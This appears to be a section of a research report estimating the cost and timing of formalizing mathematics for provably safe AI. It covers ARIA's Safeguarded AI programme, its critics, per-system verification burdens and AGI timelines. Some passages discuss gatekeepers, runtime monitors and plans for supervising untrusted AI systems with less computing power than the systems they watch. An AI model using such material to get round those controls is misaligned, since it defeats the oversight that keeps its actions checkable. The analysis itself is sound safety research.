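Extra agents help most early in a run, when many tasks are ready. The ATLAS team tested Stanley's course with different numbers of agents racing on each task until one succeeded. After four hours, one agent per task had completed 44% of the statements, while three or five agents per task had completed 62% to 68%. Towards the end of a run, a few hard statements remain, and each may need a long chain of lemmas that agents have to prove in order. If one statement in a book takes three weeks, the whole book takes at least that long, even if the other 271 take an hour each.

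Review can also delay the work. Adding all 1.04 million lines to Mathlib at its present rate of growth would take 2.6 years, even if Mathlib accepted nothing else. A separate library with its own reviewers could move faster, but someone would have to recruit and train them.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input of the middle scenario at a time. Before any change, that scenario totals $2.5 million and 9.7 person-years.

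| Input | Range | Total cost | Human work, person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished statements | 0 to $11 million | $1.8 to $12.8 million | 9.7 |
| AI price per page | $20 to $438 | $1.1 to $4.4 million | 9.7 |
| Pages | 3,000 to 8,000 | $1.9 to $5.0 million | 7 to 19 |
| Integration | A quarter of the text, to Mathlib's rate for all of it | $2.2 to $3.6 million | 6 to 21 |
| Checking | 40 minutes a statement, to one person-year a book | $2.1 to $3.0 million | 6 to 15 |

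Unfinished statements affect the budget far more than anything else. A team could cheaply narrow the budget's range by running agents on one applied textbook until they finished every statement, and recording the cost of each.

Experts' time depends most on integration, closely followed by the number of pages. Raising the de Bruijn factor from 4 to 10 more than doubles the human-only estimate but doesn't change the AI bill, because the AI price is per page of ordinary text. It still increases review time, since longer formal text takes longer to read.

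People will become the larger cost as models get cheaper. In the middle scenario, AI accounts for $1.55 million and people for $0.97 million. If model prices fell 13-fold in a year, the AI part would drop to about $0.12 million, and people would account for almost 90% of the total. Further price falls could save little unless AI also took over some of the checking and integration.

### Ten textbooks and ten thousand

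Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that research mathematics needs a much larger library, of between 1,000 and 10,000 formalized textbooks. These would define the main objects of modern mathematics and supply the tools for working with them, so that people could state the great majority of research theorems. Formalizing a new paper would then take roughly the same effort per page, whatever earlier work it relied on.

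The AI text alone would cost between $80 million and $800 million, at $80,000 for a 400-page book. In the middle scenario, each book has a full cost of about $250,000 and takes about one person-year, so the library would cost between $250 million and $2.5 billion and take 1,000 to 10,000 person-years. IFP's $112.5 million would pay for the AI text of about 1,400 books if it all went to that, but the plan also includes translation by human experts, new AI systems and demonstrations in other sciences.

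The ten textbooks for guaranteed-safe AI make up between 0.1% and 1% of that library. Even in the high scenario, with two books per subject, the share is at most 2%. It is this small because a safety project only has to support the theorems its own proofs use, whereas a research library has to support almost any theorem.

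## What the estimate means for the timing of provable safety

In the middle scenario, AI cuts the human work of formalizing ten textbooks from 117 person-years to about 10. It is tempting to conclude that provable safety has come closer by a similar factor. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Safety proofs need a formal library of applied mathematics.
2. Building that library was the slow part of the work.
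3. AI systems now build such libraries quickly.
4. So provable safety will arrive sooner.

The evidence that AI can build libraries of formalized mathematics quickly is good, even allowing for unfinished statements and human review. The claim that building the library was the slow part of reaching provable safety is much less well supported. The argument that provable safety will therefore arrive sooner also leaves out the work of proving each new system safe and the possibility that dangerous AI will arrive sooner too.

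### The case for an early date

The optimists have a better argument than this, because they expect AI to do far more than build libraries. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want powerful AI systems to also write proofs about particular machines, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

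In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA, AI would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. Together, the results would form a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped this approach could make it safe to use superhuman AI agents in under 15 years.

In an illustration in the thesis, provable safety is currently perceived to need 30 years of research. After a successful programme, the perceived figure would fall to 13 years and the real one would be 10, which correspond to 2037 and 2034 when counted from 2024. Dalrymple used these figures in a simple game-theoretic model of whether rival powers would agree to wait for safer AI. They are not forecasts based on the work involved, so a lower estimate for formalization doesn't translate directly into an earlier date.

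Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a similar theory for AI, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

Some supporters appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a formal proof exists for any property that follows logically from a system's description. But the theorem sets no useful limit on the proof's length, and it doesn't help anyone write the right description.

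### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest test of these ideas discussed here. It first aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in a field such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The plan has since changed considerably.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | ARIA publishes Dalrymple's thesis |
| Mid-2024 | The programme starts |
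| Autumn 2025 | ARIA cancels an £18 million machine-learning project and moves the money to tools |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops its next call for applications to physical systems and turns to cybersecurity |
| Spring 2026 | Ammann succeeds Dalrymple, who becomes a technical adviser |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a new thesis, and ARIA opens a £20 million cybersecurity call |
| November 2026 | ARIA's website lists eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them |
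| End of 2027 | The programme ends |

ARIA (2025) had scheduled the machine-learning project to run from the start of 2026 to the end of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations. Many of the abilities ARIA was about to fund now seemed likely to appear in general-purpose models anyway.

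The move away from physical systems had other causes. According to ARIA's programme page, the original plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but this hypothesis proved false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA's experience supports the claim that AI has become good at formal work faster than expected. It gives much less support to an early date for proofs about physical systems, because ARIA has postponed its next demonstrations of such proofs for reasons unrelated to missing theorems. The new projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used in millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. On 3 December 2026, ARIA's funding page listed a rolling call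 for cybersecurity proposals but no date for the next review.

### Does a safety proof need the library?

For the security software ARIA is now funding, most of the ten subjects could stay unformalized without delaying anything.

Even where a proof uses applied mathematics, a team can start without the library. It can assume the textbook theorems, at the risk of stating one wrongly, or settle for a weaker guarantee. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a verifier to *estimate* an upper bound on the chance of harm, as long as the estimate converges to a correct bound with more computing. Neither option is as good as a complete formal proof, but the team can add the missing mathematics later.

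ARIA is also going ahead without a finished library. It asked its theory teams for a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. Once such a language is defined, a team still has to write a model in it.

### Was the library the slow part?

An engineer who wanted a safety guarantee for a drone could have written a proof on paper from textbook theorems, without waiting for Lean. Yet no manufacturer sells a self-driving car with even a paper proof that it won't crash. Missing formal libraries may be part of the reason, since a realistic proof could be too long to check by hand, but something else must be missing too.

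Critics of guaranteed-safe AI say it lacks an accurate model of the surroundings, the measurements needed to initialize that model, and a definition of harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Ammann replied to it and other criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The critics' best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 running software that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked with a formal tool called PropCheck. The check covered bugs in the program, but not problems with the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

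ARIA prefers the example of HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break it. This is impressive evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of real machines. But the proofs were about software, and they did not rule out physical accidents such as flying into a power line.

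Some of the criticism assumes that the framework promises zero failures. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the science and technology lead of ARIA's programme, replies that it does not, because a specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the original paper, gives the example of an AI system for power infrastructure with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its permitted range.

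This is a fair correction, but the probability is only as good as the model behind it. Suppose the real disturbances in the tank are twice as strong as the engineers assumed. The growth term in the tank's proof depends on the fourth power of their strength, so it becomes 16 times as large:

$$0.0001 + 4\times\frac{16\times 2.25}{10{,}000} = 0.0145.$$

The tank's specification allowed a risk of 0.001, so the proof no longer establishes that the tank meets it. (The tank would still be very safe, and a better barrier function could show this.) Lean would accept the original proof either way, since it can't measure the disturbances.

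Modelling is much harder for a DNA synthesizer. If "safe" means that no sequence it makes could harm anyone, the model has to predict what an unknown virus does to a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

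Defenders reply that nobody proposed this. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens, and comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating anybody. That seems right, and using a list makes the proof much easier. But it also narrows the guarantee, because experts have to write the list and a new pathogen won't be on it.

A model also needs data on the state of the world when the system is switched on. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The usual way to avoid needing exact data is to assume a range of starting states. The tank proof assumed only that the temperature started within 1 degree of its target, so it covers every starting temperature in that range.

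A model that includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps much that couldn't, is called a sound overapproximation. This approach works well for temperatures but badly for people. A model in which a person might do anything is sound, but no system that talks to people would be provably safe in it. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea of useful sound approximations "risible". Another asks how anyone could build such an approximation for human psychology, since Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit it.

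One way around this is to prevent such a system from talking freely to people and let it output only what a verifier can check, such as code or settings for a power grid. The commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what share of economically valuable work the system could still do under that restriction. Nobody seems to have estimated it.

Some harms are difficult to define even with a perfect model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a specification against misinformation has to require more than truth. Ammann accepts that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system remains "genuinely hard". Her programme is funding better ways for people to write and audit them, and it also calls for monitors that compare what happens with what the model allows.

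The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and such a monitor can test that. The monitor would therefore be useful even with a real guarantee, contrary to what the commenter who mocked sound approximations thinks. In the tank, a monitor that detected the stronger disturbances could switch to a simpler backup controller before the temperature left the safe band.

Critics writing in 2024 saw little sign that AI would soon help much with building world models. That judgement may be too pessimistic by now, given how wrong ARIA's own expectations of AI turned out to be. But some of the work is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. One ARIA team, which wants to make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of supply-chain models. An AI system could draft those models in an afternoon, but it would still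 need to find out what people in the industry know.

AI-written proofs are attractive because a kernel can reject invalid ones. No kernel can reject a bad world model, so experts have to audit it or compare it with measurements, and critics expect the most trouble in this part of the job. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, expected comprehensive, auditable world models to be possible "eventually" but gave no date.

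### Paying for every system and every update

People build a library of formalized mathematics once and then maintain it, but each new AI system needs its own proof, and so does each important change to a system. If a developer retrains a neural network, the old proof does not cover the new version.

Suppose that a series of AI controllers each have the verification burden usually quoted for seL4, with 20 person-years of proof for 4 of programming. Adding the cost of the library gives these totals, in person-years:

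| Systems verified | Library by hand, 117 | Library with AI, 9.7 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 30 | 78% |
| 10 | 317 | 210 | 34% |
| 100 | 2,117 | 2,010 | 5% |

A library that takes little work to build makes an enormous difference when verifying one system, but hardly matters when verifying a hundred. Updates would add to the work for each system. If a system received one change a year as hard to re-verify as seL4's faster communication feature, which took about a person-year, ten years of updates would add half as much work as the original proof.

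The table assumes that AI helps only with the library, which is unrealistic. If AI also cut the proof work for each controller tenfold, 100 systems would take about 210 person-years instead of 2,010. For widespread use, AI's ability to verify particular systems matters much more than its ability to formalize textbooks.

The size of the burden for AI agents is still unknown, but it should be fairly easy to measure. One agent would write a program from a specification, and another agent using the same model would prove the program correct. The burden is the number of tokens used for the proof divided by the number used for the program. CLEVER, the collection of small programming problems discussed earlier, already separates the two jobs but does not report the tokens used for each. No ratio for a large program written and verified by AI agents appears to have been published since.

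Success rates are easier to find. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 test in which AI models had to write verified programs from 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proving to automatic solvers, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then. But a success rate doesn't account for the tokens used, so a proof that takes a thousand times as many tokens as its program still counts as a success.

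ARIA's budgets give a rough idea of the cost. The call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify security software, and a typical team has two to four people. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They take six weeks to build and verify something, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, on average. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing alone could cost £1.6 million. Each project would cost more than the $2.5 million in the middle estimate for all ten textbooks.

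A high burden is a particular problem for supervising AI, because many plans for controlling untrusted AI systems assume that the supervisors have less computing power than the systems they watch. If a proof takes ten times as much computing power to produce as the program, supervisors who have to write the proof will need more computing power than those systems. One solution is to require whoever wants to run the code to supply the proof, much as companies that sell software to American banks pay for their own security audits. Another is to verify only small, critical parts, such as the barrier between an AI agent and the internet.

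Someone also has to check that the machine in use matches the one in the proof. A buyer can run a proof checker on a laptop but can't easily inspect every circuit, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet has no access to the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys. Ammann lists this matching problem among those that still need research. Until there is a cheap solution, inspections will add to the cost of every machine.

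### How far a tenfold saving moves the date

Suppose a project needs $L$ years to build its library, $M$ years to write and test the world model and specification, and $V$ years for the final proof. Different people can do the first two jobs at the same time, but the final proof needs both. The project then takes

$$\max(L, M) + V \text{ years.}$$

At the estimated 117 person-years, a dozen people formalizing the mathematics by hand would need about ten years to complete the library for a chemical plant whose behaviour engineers understand well. Suppose the model of the plant takes two years and is built at the same time as the library, and the final proof takes one year after both are finished. A project that started in January 2027 would then finish in January 2038. If formalization became ten times faster, the library would take one year and the project would finish in January 2030, eight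 years earlier.

Now consider an AI system that gives medical advice to the public. Five experts working with AI build the library in two years, but writing an acceptable model of patients and a definition of harm takes ten years. The final proof again takes one year.

| | Library | Model and specification | Final proof | Finished | Finished if formalization is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
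| Chemical plant | 10 years | 2 years | 1 year | January 2038 | January 2030 |
| Medical advice | 2 years | 10 years | 1 year | January 2038 | January 2038 |

The tenfold saving doesn't change the date for the medical system. Even if one small team had to do all the work in sequence, the saving would bring the date forward by only 1.8 years out of 13.

The modelling times are invented, and nobody has good figures for them, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Building the library faster helps only until the model becomes the slower job. At the chemical plant, this happens when the library takes two years, so most of the tenfold saving is useful but the last part is wasted. In the middle scenario, AI already cuts the human work twelvefold, so a second tenfold saving wouldn't help the plant.

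The formula is probably too favorable to formalization because it assumes that a tenth of the work takes a tenth of the time, while reviewers may still need months to agree on definitions. But it also leaves out AI help with the final proof, which could bring both dates forward by up to a year.

### Less work, but also less time

In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Digg, on 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%.

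If five experts started now and the middle estimate were right, they would finish the ten textbooks at the end of 2028, near the start of Hassabis's range and about a year after Legg's date. With an unlimited budget, they might finish in the second half of 2027. In the high scenario, ten experts would need five years and finish at the end of 2031. So if Hassabis's forecast is right, the mathematics could plausibly be ready in time, though it would be close. The chemical plant's proof would not be ready until 2030 even with fast formalization, and Dalrymple's illustrative ten years of research would end in 2034.

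These forecasts suggest that a plan with a ten-year modelling stage is unlikely to help with the first very capable systems. They are not exact deadlines, because an AI system could become dangerous before it matches people at everything, and a proof that arrives later could still be useful.

Faster AI progress doesn't solve this by itself, because it brings the danger forward as well. Suppose the library takes two years, the model four and the final proof one, so that the project finishes after five years, while dangerous AI arrives after three. The proof is two years late. If AI progress then doubles in speed, the library takes one year, the final proof takes six months, and dangerous AI arrives after 18 months. What happens next depends on the modelling:

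- If the model still takes four years, the project finishes after 4.5 years and is three years late.
- If the model takes two years, the project finishes after 2.5 years and is one year late.

In the first case, faster AI makes matters worse, even though it halves the time needed for all the mathematics. In the second, everything happens twice as fast and the proof is still late. For the proof to be on time, AI would have to speed up the safety work more than it speeds up the arrival of the danger.

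This is why some critics think the plan would come too late. They argue that AI could fill the gaps in modelling only once it was far more capable than people, and that the danger would already be here by then. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mostly agrees, but thinks the plan's goal of securing software is worth keeping because AI can already help with it.

ARIA has made much the same choice. In ARIA's interview about the change of plan, Dalrymple said that shorter timelines mean results are needed sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. Such a firewall needs a precise specification and a lot of proof, but probably no stochastic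 calculus.

Even this plan needs AI systems that do roughly as people ask, because people will rely on them to draft specifications and point out hidden assumptions. Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
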